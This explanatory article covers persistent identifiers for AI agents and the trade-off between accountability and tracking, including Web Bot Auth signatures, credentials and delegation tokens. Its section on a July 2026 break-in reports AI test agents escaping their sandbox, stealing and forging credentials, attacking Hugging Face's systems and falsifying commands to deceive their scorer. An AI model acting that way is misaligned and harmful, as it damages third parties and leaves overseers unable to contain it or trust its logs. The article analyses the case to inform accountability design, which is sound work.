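# Persistent identifiers for AI agents: accountability and the risk of tracking

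## What an agent identifier names, and what it means to link two actions

A persistent identifier for an AI agent is a value that stays the same over time, which the agent presents to websites and businesses so that they can recognise it when it returns. An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, such as browsing, buying or writing to others. People who want such identifiers mostly want accountability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "traceable identity", under which people should be able to find out which agent took a given action, whom it was working for and what it had permission to do, even as agents work across many tools and services. But an identifier that makes this possible also lets whoever receives it assemble a history of the agent's actions, and much of that history is the history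 of the person who uses the agent.

That person is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation for whom it acts. The operator is the company or person who runs the software. An engineer who runs an agent on a home computer is both principal and operator, while someone who uses a technology company's assistant is only the principal. The service is the website, business or other agent that the agent contacts (standards documents call it the relying party). *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, describes the arrangement as a permission passed from one party to another. The person grants the permission and decides what it covers, how much it allows and when it ends. The operator's software carries it to the service, which checks it before doing anything.

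Suppose a person with a chronic illness gives an agent three errands in one week. The agent books a flight to another city, choosing a short journey and an aisle seat because of the illness. It asks a clinic there, without giving a name, whether it treats the condition. It also applies for a job in that city, which the person's current employer must not find out about. The airline, the clinic and the recruiter each see only one errand.

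### Four things an identifier may name

Flanagan (2026), a specialist in digital identity, observes in the essay *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that people want to identify agents for different reasons, each requiring different information. If an agent overspends, whoever settles the bill has to know which parties took part and what authority each had. A website operator who wants to offer agents a more efficient way to fetch information has to know only that a visitor is an agent. Some purposes may not require an identity.

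An identifier can name the operator, the product, the instance (one running copy of the agent) or the principal. This choice determines how many people share the identifier, and therefore how much a service can learn from seeing it twice.

| The identifier names | In the example | Who else carries the same value | What a service can join up |
|---|---|---|---|
| the operator | the company that runs the assistant | all the company's customers | very little about any one of them |
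| the product | the assistant, perhaps in a given version | all users of that assistant | very little, though the crowd is smaller |
| the instance | the copy that runs the traveller's errands | nobody, while the copy runs | everything that copy does |
| the principal | the traveller | nobody | everything that any of the traveller's agents does |

Present systems often fail to distinguish these. OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorise one program to act at another service without handing over a password, gives each piece of client software an identifier. An agent platform registers once and then runs a separate instance for each user or task, so every session "collapses into one identity" (McGuinness, 2026, *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*). A service that wants to block one misbehaving instance cannot tell it from the others. McGuinness's profile, an individual's draft that is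 not yet a standard, would add separate fields for the instance, the platform and the model. Many organisations do not yet give agents identities of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% treat agents as having them, while 45.6% run agents on shared access keys.

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four layers: the trained model, the configured agent (a model plus its instructions and tools), the running process, and the authority that a human or organisation has delegated. The table above treats the first two as a single product. The layers do not correspond one to one, since one model can underlie many agents and one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances.

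The instance is the hardest of the four to pin down. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and consults agents from other companies on the way. Three months later the police call about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, and by then some of the agents no longer exist. Were the assistant and its copies one agent, or eighteen? The paper distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts the agents themselves into lasting, separate units. A thin identifier can link an action to its principal even if nobody settles how many agents there were.

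An instance identifier can also come to identify the principal without anyone planning it. If one copy serves one person for two years, its identifier singles out that person as surely as a customer number would. McGuinness warns that an instance identifier can be used to link every request the instance makes, so platforms should end an instance with the task or session it represents, and should not let the identifier become a stable pseudonym for the user across contexts the user would consider separate. A service that receives the identifier cannot tell from it alone whether the platform follows this advice.

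### Identifiers, attributes and credentials

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guide for people who design internet standards, defines an identifier as a data object that refers uniquely to one identity in some context. An attribute is a property that many may share. A hash of a model's weights, a short value computed from them, can be mistaken for an identifier because it looks like a serial number. But two deployments of the same weights have the same hash, so for anyone trying to pick out the traveller's agent, the hash is an attribute, like eye colour.

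A credential is a signed statement about its holder that others can check. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three roles: an issuer makes and signs the claims, a holder keeps them, and a verifier requests and validates them. A credential can contain an identifier but doesn't have to. An airline could use one that reads "may spend up to 400 euros on air travel before Friday" even though it names nobody. The Singapore document calls for unique identifiers as well as credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent cannot pass on.

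The distinction matters because people easily confuse authentication, which establishes who is making a request, with authorization, which establishes whether they may do what they request. Loosemore has the service verify the operator's digital signature, which signed web requests can supply, and then separately check whether the person's permission covers this exact action and is still in force. As Flanagan notes, the result of one check is a poor guide to the other. Knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to allow it, and a service can establish that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a useful identity record names the instance, the operator, the authorizing human or process, the available tools, the delegated scope, the period of validity and the evidence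 needed to reconstruct later actions. An investigator would want all of this information, but a clinic answering a general question about treatment needs hardly any of it.

### When two actions are linkable

The standard vocabulary for tracking comes from *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010). Two actions are linkable for a particular observer if that observer can sufficiently distinguish whether they are related, and unlinkable otherwise. Under the paper's test for messages, two messages with n possible senders are unlinkable if the probability that they share a sender stays close to 1/n.

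The test shows how much the four kinds of identifier differ. If a product has a million users, all equally likely to act, two requests that carry only the product's name have about a one-in-a-million chance of coming from the same user, which is too low to link them. If both requests carry the same instance identifier and the instance serves one person, the chance is close to 1.

The anonymity set is everyone who, as far as the observer can tell, could have performed an action. Its size depends on what the observer knows, so the same request may hide the traveller among a million people when the clinic is the observer but among only three when the operator is. Even in a large set, a member who is far more likely than the rest to have acted has little protection, and adding more unlikely members does not change that. Pfitzmann and Hansen also assume that observers do not forget, so the set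 for a given action can shrink but never grow. A million people who sign up for the assistant in March do not help hide someone who used it in January. A new identifier also does not undo the links an observer has already made through the old one.

Linking is different from naming. *Privacy Terminology* (Hansen, Tschofenig and Smith, 2011), an early draft on the same subject, uses "profiling" for learning about a subject who stays anonymous. An observer may know which game someone plays and which articles they read without knowing who they are. But an anonymous profile can easily become identifiable. Cooper and colleagues describe a website without logins that compares its logs with those of a site that requires them. One match is enough to make the first site's visitors identifiable. In the example, the clinic has an anonymous question and the airline has a name from a passport. If both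 hold the same agent identifier, the question can be linked to that name.

Actions can also be linked without an assigned identifier. Hansen and colleagues call any parameter that an observer can see and use to connect one item with another a "linking identifier". They mention that style, favourite phrases and repeated grammatical mistakes can connect messages whose senders left no label.

### Measuring identifying information in bits

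A combination of attributes can single someone out even when many people share each attribute. If a fraction p of a population has a trait, learning that someone has it gives −log₂(p) bits of identifying information. Each bit halves the anonymity set. A trait shared by half the population gives 1 bit, one shared by a quarter gives 2, and singling out one person among 8 billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 33 bits.

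A primer by EFF, the American digital-rights organisation, uses the 2007 world population of about 6.6 billion, from which identifying one person takes 32.6 bits of information. Knowing someone's birthday provides −log₂(1/365), or 8.5 bits, and knowing that they live in a particular Louisville postcode with 452 residents provides 23.8. Together these make 32.3 bits, just short of the total needed, and knowing the person's gender adds one more.

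Such sums are valid only if the traits are independent. A star sign gives an observer 3.6 bits on its own, but nothing if the observer already knows the person's birthday. An observer who knows only that the person was born in December gains 1.6 bits from learning that they are a Capricorn, because 10 of the 31 December birthdays fall under that sign. Each new probability should therefore be calculated among the people who are still candidates.

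The same arithmetic applies to the errands. An assistant with a million users worldwide gives away about 13 bits by its product name, which leaves 20 to find. Say that one user in 1,000 books a flight to the city that week (10 bits) and one in 2,000 writes to the clinic (11 bits). If the two were independent, they would give 21 bits, and the traveller would more likely than not be the only user who did both. They are not independent, since the clinic is in the city and some patients fly in to visit it. If one in 20 of the 500 users who write to the clinic also books the flight, the flight adds only 4.3 bits and 25 candidates remain. (The fractions are invented, but real ones would behave in the same way.)

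All of this assumes the observer knows that one agent did both things. The airline alone has 1,000 candidates and the clinic alone has 500. If they compare records but cannot tell which booking goes with which enquiry, they cannot add their bits of information together. A shared identifier does harm by letting observers combine facts that were fairly harmless in separate logs. Combining facts has also become cheaper. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found, in a study of consenting volunteers, that AI agents assembling dossiers from public traces matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost.

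### What the joined record reveals

Flanagan grants that much of the problem is old, since companies have tracked people's browsing for decades, but argues that an agent's record can be worse than a browser's. It may show what the person was trying to accomplish, the constraints they were under and the decisions they were willing to hand over. A browsing history might show that somebody looked at several airlines, while the agent's requests also show a limit on journey time and an insistence on an aisle seat. The seat becomes evidence of an illness when it is linked to the question to the clinic, and the flight dates suggest an interview when they are linked to the job application. None of the three services needed to know any of that to do its part. Engineers are also working on ways for agents to communicate intent and pass delegated authority from one service to the next, so services may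 receive some of this information directly instead of having to infer it.

The airline and the recruiter already have the traveller's name, so they could match their records without an agent identifier, and no identifier design can prevent that. But an agent identifier could also link what the agent does without giving a name. Here that includes its dealings with the clinic, and it would normally include looking up fares it did not book and reading vacancies it did not apply for. People leave far more of these traces than signed forms, and the traces are often more revealing.

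Flanagan offers an argument and an example, but no measurements. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) provides some support. It studied what an internet provider could learn from a research agent's encrypted traffic, which reveals the sites the agent contacts, their order and the timing, but not the content. A single question sent the agent to between 70 and 140 different sites. The researchers recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts from that trail, and inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits over several sessions. Their data mixed real search queries with queries written for invented personas, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary users. An internet provider also sees the whole trail without needing an identifier to link it, whereas an airline or a clinic sees only its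 own part. If the agent used the same identifier with each service, services that pooled their logs could reconstruct much of the trail.

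## What accountability requires of an identifier

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, argue that agents should carry identifiers despite the risk of tracking, at least in some settings. They cite aircraft tail numbers, which lead to maintenance and incident histories, and product serial numbers, which let manufacturers recall products or answer for their faults. Their proposed ID combines a unique identifier for one instance of an AI system with attributes such as the operator's name, test results for the underlying system or a record of earlier incidents. They define an instance as one user and one history of interaction, so a new chat with the same assistant would get a new ID.

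Such an ID can help people check a system before dealing with it. Suppose a person is about to send sensitive information to somebody else's agent and wants to know that no attacker has taken over the agent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. An auditor could examine the agent's history and attach a certificate to its ID. The person needs the ID to know that the certificate belongs to this agent. But letting the auditor see the whole history creates a privacy problem, so Chan and colleagues suggest that auditors might test the agent's behaviour instead.

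IDs could also show investigators where to look. In another scenario, a user sets up an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents through several different operators. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call, and that ID links to the ID of the agent that created it. Police follow the links back to the original agent and get the user's details from that agent's operator, with a warrant if they need one. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably do the same with IP addresses, so an ID might only save time in this case.

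The remaining use is to stop repeated misconduct. If a shopping agent malfunctions and floods discussion forums with spam, each forum can already revoke the agent's access key or block its network address, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If every forum sees the same ID, the operator receives several complaints about one instance and can shut it down. A new forum could also look up the instance's past incidents and refuse it. Both responses require many services to see the same ID, which is also what makes tracking possible.

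Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs create privacy risks. An identifier alone reveals nothing about the user, but the times and details in an incident report may. If an operator keeps a table linking IDs to user accounts, hackers can steal it or a government can demand it. Services could log IDs much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites, and a long-lived instance would reveal a lot about its user's preferences. Advertisers and political campaigns could then try to influence that person's agent. They also expect pressure to attach more information to IDs once they exist. If some trait of users correlated with fraud, for example, services might rank people by it and unfairly turn some away. If most agents deal only with agents that have IDs, people will have little choice about using IDs.

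For these reasons, the paper recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people. Services could slow down agents without IDs but should still admit them. An ID should include the user's identity only when the stakes are high, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure.

### From an action to a principal

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) divides the path from a harmful act to a legal person into two links. The first connects the action to an agent, for instance through a signature that only that agent could have made. The second connects the agent to its principal. A court needs both links, but either can be missing. An airline might hold a signed booking from an agent that it cannot connect to anyone, or it might know that the traveller has an agent but be unable to show that this agent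 made the booking.

The first link also requires deciding how many actions should leave a signed record. An agent could sign once when it connects to a service, once for each request, or once for each message. More signatures give better evidence of what the agent did, but they also let the service trace more actions to the same agent.

He and colleagues then distinguish four ideas of what makes agents accountable:

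- **Transparency:** operators or the public can watch what agents do.
- **Reputation:** agents have lasting public identities and track records, which others consult before trusting them.
- **Prevention:** restrictions block harmful actions before they happen.
- **Attribution:** there is a reliable path from a harmful action to a definite legal person, which opens only through due legal process.

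They consider all four valuable but argue that only attribution carries legal force. People can monitor everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. A ruined reputation does not compensate the victim, and no preventive system catches everything.

The paper's four authors have an interest in this conclusion, because the paper presents a Chinese national identity system for agents, built around attribution, that they say they built. One works for Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong company, and the other three work for the State Information Center, the China Organization Data Service and the China Internet Network Information Center. The China Internet Network Information Center runs the system's main services with a joint venture majority-owned by the State Information Center. The paper came out before the system's public launch and reports no measurements.

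Their claim about lawsuits is correct but close to true by definition. They ask whether each idea is sufficient for a legal remedy, and a remedy against a person requires someone to enforce it against. Attribution is not sufficient either. A claimant usually still has to show that the principal did something wrong, and Arbel and colleagues point out that the principal may be dead, out of the court's reach or unable to pay. He and colleagues accept that attribution may lead only to a front man. Chan and colleagues add that an attacker may have used someone else's ID, so investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive.

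The law can also help prevent harm. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that a government could require banks to check agents' IDs before large transfers. Some victims could get compensation without attribution. A marketplace could take a deposit from every agent and pay victims out of it, without learning who any of the principals were.

These objections leave room for a narrower claim, that somebody must be able to find the principal afterwards if a victim of fraud, injury or breach of contract is to sue. The service doesn't need to know who the principal is beforehand. He and colleagues make the same point when they distinguish binding an agent to a principal from disclosing the principal. In the Chinese system, two government agencies each hold half of the link between agent and principal, and the businesses that deal with the agent hold neither half.

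### What websites need to know

Most of what websites want to do about automated visitors will never reach a court. Nottingham (2026) lists these purposes in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, a document for a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The "bots" include search-engine crawlers and monitoring tools as well as personal agents. For each purpose, Nottingham asks whether the site must link the bot to a real-world person or organisation, and how controversial the purpose is.

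| What the site wants to do | Does it need a real-world identity? | Do people dispute it? |
|---|---|---|
| limit bots that send too many requests | no, if it judges abuse by behaviour | not much |
| admit bots on an allow list, or refuse those on a deny list | yes | yes |
| admit bots that meet a condition, such as payment or certification | not necessarily | yes |
| show bots different content, for instance by hiding prices | usually, unless it treats all bots alike or in groups | probably, if the bot's side has not agreed |
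| check whether bots follow its rules | not necessarily, though it may need one to act on the results | no |
| separate bots from people in its visitor statistics | no | no, if this involves no personal data or tracking |
| recognise services that work for it, such as uptime monitors | yes | no, though it may fall outside the group's remit |

A site can limit the volume of requests without telling bots from people, since only the behaviour matters. At present sites mostly block the IP address, which also shuts out anyone else who uses that address and gives those blocked by mistake no explanation. Allow lists and deny lists, however, require a way to identify who is on them, and they are among the most disputed uses. Critics fear that a standard way to authenticate bots could lead to every bot having to authenticate itself, which would make it harder for newcomers to compete with established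 companies. Others object that sites would gain too much power over how people read them, including people who use accessibility tools or agents.

The real-world identity on a deny list need not be the user's. For a search engine's crawler, the company's name is enough. Personal agents are harder, because a site that lists the operator refuses all of that operator's customers because of one. To refuse only the offender, the site must recognise the same agent or user when they return. It doesn't need a name for this, and other sites don't need to recognise the same identifier.

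Bot operators also have reasons to want authentication. A small operator that rents servers loses its reputation when it moves to a new IP address, and it may suffer for what others do from a shared address. Sites may also block a bot because an impostor has used its name. Nottingham adds that a standard format would help honest operators explain what their bots are doing. All of this requires sites to recognize a bot from one visit to the next, but recognizing a bot that serves thousands of people reveals very little about any of them.

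### Agents that copy themselves

Recognising a returning agent is difficult if the agent can copy itself. Chan and colleagues propose that if a user asks an assistant to regenerate an answer and then continues from both versions, the two branches should get separate IDs, because events in one no longer affect the other. If software merges two instances, the result would also get a new ID, since the originals can keep running alongside it. In both cases, the new IDs would link to the old ones so that an agent cannot escape its record of malfunctions by copying itself. An instance that a user saves and later reloads would keep its ID.

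Users can get round these rules by pasting an old conversation into a new chat. The operator will then see two unrelated instances unless it searches the user's inputs for similarities, and Chan and colleagues think such invasive measures may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. A user can also combine two instances in software on a home computer, where the operator cannot see that they now form one system. These workarounds weaken any penalty applied to an instance. Blocking a copy barely inconveniences its user if a replacement is ready in seconds, so the penalty has to apply to something harder to replace, such as an account, a deposit or the principal.

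Links between copies can also undo privacy. Suppose the traveller's assistant uses a separate instance for each errand. If all three IDs link to the same parent, and the airline, the clinic and the recruiter can read the links, they can connect the errands as easily as if one instance had run them all. Chan and colleagues would let operators hide some attributes from some parties, so an operator could withhold the links until an investigator had grounds to ask for them. A service could still report a misbehaving instance without seeing the links.

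Copying is less of a problem for thin identification, which only has to lead back to a human. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules that require banks to verify their customers, but they expect resistance from more than just criminals. Anyone who uses an agent risks being liable for what it does, and so has some reason to want it to be untraceable. Starting a new instance is also far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

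Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identification would not be enough even if it worked perfectly. When a shop employee commits murder, the law punishes the employee, and punishes the employer only if it encouraged the crime or could reasonably have prevented it. People who use agents are often in the employer's position. They cannot foresee everything the agent will decide, and if they checked every decision there would be little point in delegating. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to act on agents directly, for instance by confiscating their funds. That requires thick identification, because the penalty has to fall on the agent that caused the harm.

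Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The agents in charge would need its money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would share control only with agents that had the same goals. Companies that shared control with agents that had different goals would waste their resources and fail. In time, the argument goes, each surviving company would behave like a single agent and try to avoid fines.

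Nobody has tested this prediction about how agents and markets will behave. Using such companies for everyday errands would also be bad for privacy. Every act of an algorithmic corporation must carry a certificate that uniquely identifies it, so a traveller who used one company for everything would present the same identifier to every service. With thin identification, the three errands could carry three unrelated identifiers, as long as a court with good reason could trace each one to the traveller.

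### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on its servers, stole credentials and spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours from a record of more than 17,000 events. But the company did not know which model had powered the agents, and it could not name a culprit when it reported the break-in to law enforcement. This is what He and colleagues mean when they say that visibility is not attribution. Still, Hugging Face had already removed the intruders by closing the security holes, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials, and none of that required knowing who they were.

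The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The company did not know what they had done. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to the technical report OpenAI later published, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems on 19 July. Investigators found that the agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account on an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

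It took nine days from the first known command on a Hugging Face server to connect the attack with OpenAI, and this depended on OpenAI investigating its own systems and getting in touch. An operator with something to hide would not have done so. If the agents' requests had carried a signed operator identifier, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it detected the attack, by 16 July at the latest. OpenAI might then have stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents took control of part of its own infrastructure. Hugging Face would have needed only the operator's name to make that call, without having to tell one agent from another.

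OpenAI needed to tell individual agents apart, and instance identifiers would have helped. The agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside an internal software store. They had written to an earlier board there with a credential that many of them shared. OpenAI withdrew that credential in early July, but on 8 July agents began a new board through a part of the store that required no login, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which takes its timeline from a talk by OpenAI. Credentials could not show which agent had written what on either board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new board in the period they studied and about 700 joined the attack. The agents chose their own names, and two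 with the same task called themselves PHASEONE10841 and PHASEONE[big].

An instance identifier would still have been only as reliable as the records attached to it. Many agents tried to disguise their actions from the test's automated scorer, and some found ways to run a command other than the one shown in their transcript. Wijk and colleagues found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

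The requests to Hugging Face also probably would not have carried an ID. An operator can attach IDs to requests that leave by an approved route, but these agents had no such route. They reached the internet through a flaw in the software store and passed some requests through public services, including one that takes screenshots of web pages. They also used credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online. One agent found 14 of these and posted them to the message board. Requests made with these credentials would have pointed to those users, not to OpenAI. Hugging Face could have demanded a signed ID from every automated visitor, but the agents had also stolen a signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials for the software store. They might well have tried to forge IDs in the same way.

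Knowing that the agents were OpenAI's did not settle the legal question. Hugging Face's chief executive said his company believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said the case would probably raise questions about liability. An ID could have shown sooner whose agents they were, but not whether OpenAI had tested them carelessly.

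The incident poses an even harder problem for thick identification. PHASEONE[big] gave out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often passed on in part, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with it. Counting this as either one agent or hundreds would leave something out. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Penalizing individual agents might not have deterred them, although some already expected to fail and so had little to lose. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Links between parents and copies would not have connected the two groups, since the later agents had only picked up what the earlier ones left. An operator identifier would have identified OpenAI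 in both cases.

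## How current proposals attach an identity to an agent

Web Bot Auth is a draft proposal that would let websites check which operator's software sent a request, using a signed operator identifier. Such an identifier could have led Hugging Face to OpenAI days earlier if the agents had carried one. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google. Other proposals identify the individual agent or the person behind it, which creates more ways to track people.

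### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Websites now recognise bots mainly by IP address and by the User-Agent, a line of text that a program sends to identify itself. Anyone can copy that line. An agent that drives an ordinary browser may also have to send the browser's User-Agent so that pages display properly. An operator could instead agree a secret with each website, but would have to do this for every site its agents might visit. Web Bot Auth uses a digital signature, which a site can check even if it has never dealt with the operator.

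1. The operator creates a key pair. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and gives out the public key, which lets anyone check them.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own domain. The file can list several keys and the dates between which each is valid.
3. When the agent requests a page, its software signs selected parts of the request. It then adds the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of the directory.
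4. On the first visit, the service downloads the directory from that address. It can keep a copy for later visits.
5. The service picks out the key that the request refers to and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the service attributes the request to the directory's address and decides how to respond.

If the traveller's assistant looked up fares on the airline's site, its request might look like this (with added line breaks and shortened values):

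```
GET /fares/lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1790000000; expires=1790000300;
    keyid="k7Rw...e2Q"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mZ4x...9A==:
```

The names that begin with @ stand for the request's method (GET, which asks for a page), the site's domain and the page's path. Meunier and Major require every signature to cover either the domain or the page's full address, as well as the entry that names the directory. The signature must also include its creation and expiry times, a thumbprint of the key (a short value computed from it) and a tag that marks it as a Web Bot Auth signature. They recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and the one above lasts five minutes.

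Covering the method and path is optional, but it limits the damage if somebody copies the signature. If the signature covered only the domain, a copy would work for any page or action on the airline's site until the signature expired.

None of these fields covers the body of a request, which would normally contain a booking or a job application. An agent can also sign a digest of the body, but the draft leaves this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. In a dispute, a minimal signature could therefore show that the assistant contacted the airline, but not what it booked.

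### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key listed in the directory signed those fields, but not that the operator is honest or that a user authorised the request.

The service can draw even this limited conclusion only if it records which address each key came from. If the airline looks up keys by thumbprint alone, an impostor can publish a key at its own address, wait for the airline to store it, and then sign with that key while naming another company's directory. The airline will find that it already has the key, skip the download and blame the other company, which has no way of noticing.

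The lasting identifier is the address of the operator's key directory, so an operator can replace its keys every month and services will still recognise it. But an operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest bots that want sites to recognise them. The protocol therefore suits allow lists better than deny lists. It also has no quick way to cancel a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but a service that has stored a copy will keep accepting the key until it refreshes that copy.

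An address helps the victim of a misbehaving agent more if it leads to someone who will answer. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public card on which an operator can give its bot's name, a contact address, the purpose of its visits and whether a user triggers them. Nearly all the fields are optional, and the proposal's privacy section was still largely unwritten in June 2026.

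### The working group and its charter

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up its Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025. The charter, in the IESG's *WG Action* (2025), covers search crawlers, web archives, AI training crawlers and agents that act for end users. The group will not work on authenticating the end user, tracking particular bots or giving them reputations, detecting bots that do not identify themselves, or traffic between agents.

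The charter limits what the group may standardise, but not what websites do with the results. Meunier and Major want a site to be able to recognise a party it has dealt with before, and they expect sites to group their logs by directory address. Two sites that keep such logs can compare them. The protocol has no feature for sharing opinions about a bot, but a shared address makes it easy to build one elsewhere.

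The work is behind schedule. The group had planned to submit its two main specifications for approval by April 2026 and its operational advice by August. But at a session in November 2025, several participants objected to the documents and asked the group to define the problem and the use cases first, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). In early September 2026, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page still listed no documents against any of the three milestones. Meunier and Major's text became a working-group draft on 1 September and is not yet a standard, although programmers have written versions for Chrome, Python, PHP and the Apache web server. One of the objectors has since co-written an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), which would let sites admit and limit bots without tying a request to a particular sender.

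### How many people share a key

If a company signs all its customers' requests with the same few keys, a signature shows only which product a customer used, so it does not link the traveller's fare search to their question to the clinic.

However, the format does not require an operator to use the same key for all its customers. Meunier and Major recommend that each automated client have its own key pair, so that sites can attribute requests correctly. If an operator followed this advice by giving each customer's copy of the assistant its own key, the key's thumbprint would identify that copy, even though the directory's address would still identify the company. An operator could also give each customer a separate address, because two of the draft's three kinds of address can use any path on a domain.

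People who run their own agents are the most exposed to tracking. In one example in the draft, a user called Alice has an agent that signs with an address on her own domain. Every service the agent visits would see that address, which nobody else would share. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to a particular person makes tracking possible, and they suggest keys that represent a role, a company or a bot. This is only advice, and in a recent revision they removed the formal wording that standards use for requirements and recommendations. They also advise operators to change keys regularly to limit tracking, but this would not help Alice, because services would still recognise her address. She would have more privacy as one of a large company's million customers, although the company could then see everything her agent did.

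The draft *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) includes an option to send the public key inside the request under a pseudonym. If Alice's agent made a new key for each service, the keys would not link her visits across services, but using one key everywhere would link them as well as a name would. In either case, anyone the agent harmed would have no address to contact.

### Decentralized identifiers and credentials

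Web Bot Auth deals with only part of the problem. *Web bot auth Glossary* (Meunier, 2025) separates three tasks: identifying the organisation that runs a bot, identifying a user's account, and checking an attribute without identifying anyone. Several other designs identify the agent or its user, and some can do more than one of these tasks.

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a string that its holder can create without asking a central authority. It leads to a document that lists the holder's public keys. The World Wide Web Consortium published the DID standard in 2022. An agent would use a DID together with credentials in a standard format called verifiable credentials.

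Suppose the traveller's instance of the assistant has its own DID. The operator issues a credential confirming that the DID belongs to one of its assistants, and the traveller issues another letting the holder spend up to 400 euros on flights. When the agent tries to book, the airline sends it a random number to sign and checks the signature against the public key in the DID's document. A valid signature shows that the agent controls the DID. The airline then checks the issuers' signatures on the two credentials and whether either credential has expired or been withdrawn.

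A DID can name an operator, an instance or a person, so the choice of technology does not determine how much tracking is possible. The assistant could use a new DID for each service to keep its visits from being linked, but its credentials can still link them. The traveller has to sign the spending permission with a key, and if the key is always the same, it identifies the traveller directly. Even if a credential names nobody, two services that receive it can match its signature, because an ordinary digital signature is in practice unique. And if the airline asks the operator whether a credential is still valid, the operator learns that the assistant visited the airline.

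### Delegation tokens

Many services already have an account for the agent's user. A calendar service, for example, uses the account to determine whose calendar to change. The simplest approach is to give the agent the same access token as the user's own software, but then the service cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025), the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, instead recommends tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

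*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a token that lets an agent called agent-42 write to a calendar. The token lists the server that issued it, the one service that should accept it, the permission, the expiry time and a delegation chain from user-123 to agent-42. If the agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, it can exchange the token for one with narrower permissions and one more name in the chain.

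This helps accountability because the calendar service can see who authorised a change and which agent made it. The service can also withdraw the agent's access without locking out the user. The token's short life limits what a thief could do with it but offers little protection against tracking, because the next token will normally contain the same user ID. This hardly matters with a calendar service that already knows the user, but if the clinic and the recruiter each received a token containing user-123, they could use it to link their records. Whoever runs the server that issues the tokens can also see which services the agent asks to use.

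### Payment credentials

A shop that accepts orders from agents needs to know that each agent is genuine and, at checkout, who is paying. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, handles these two checks separately. The agent first signs its request with the same kind of signature that Web Bot Auth uses. The signature covers the shop's domain and the path of the page, and it includes a one-time number and a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

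The agent can also send a second signed object that lets the shop recognise a returning customer. It contains information about the customer, such as an identity token and details of their location and device. Another object contains payment details. The one-time number ties these objects to the signed request.

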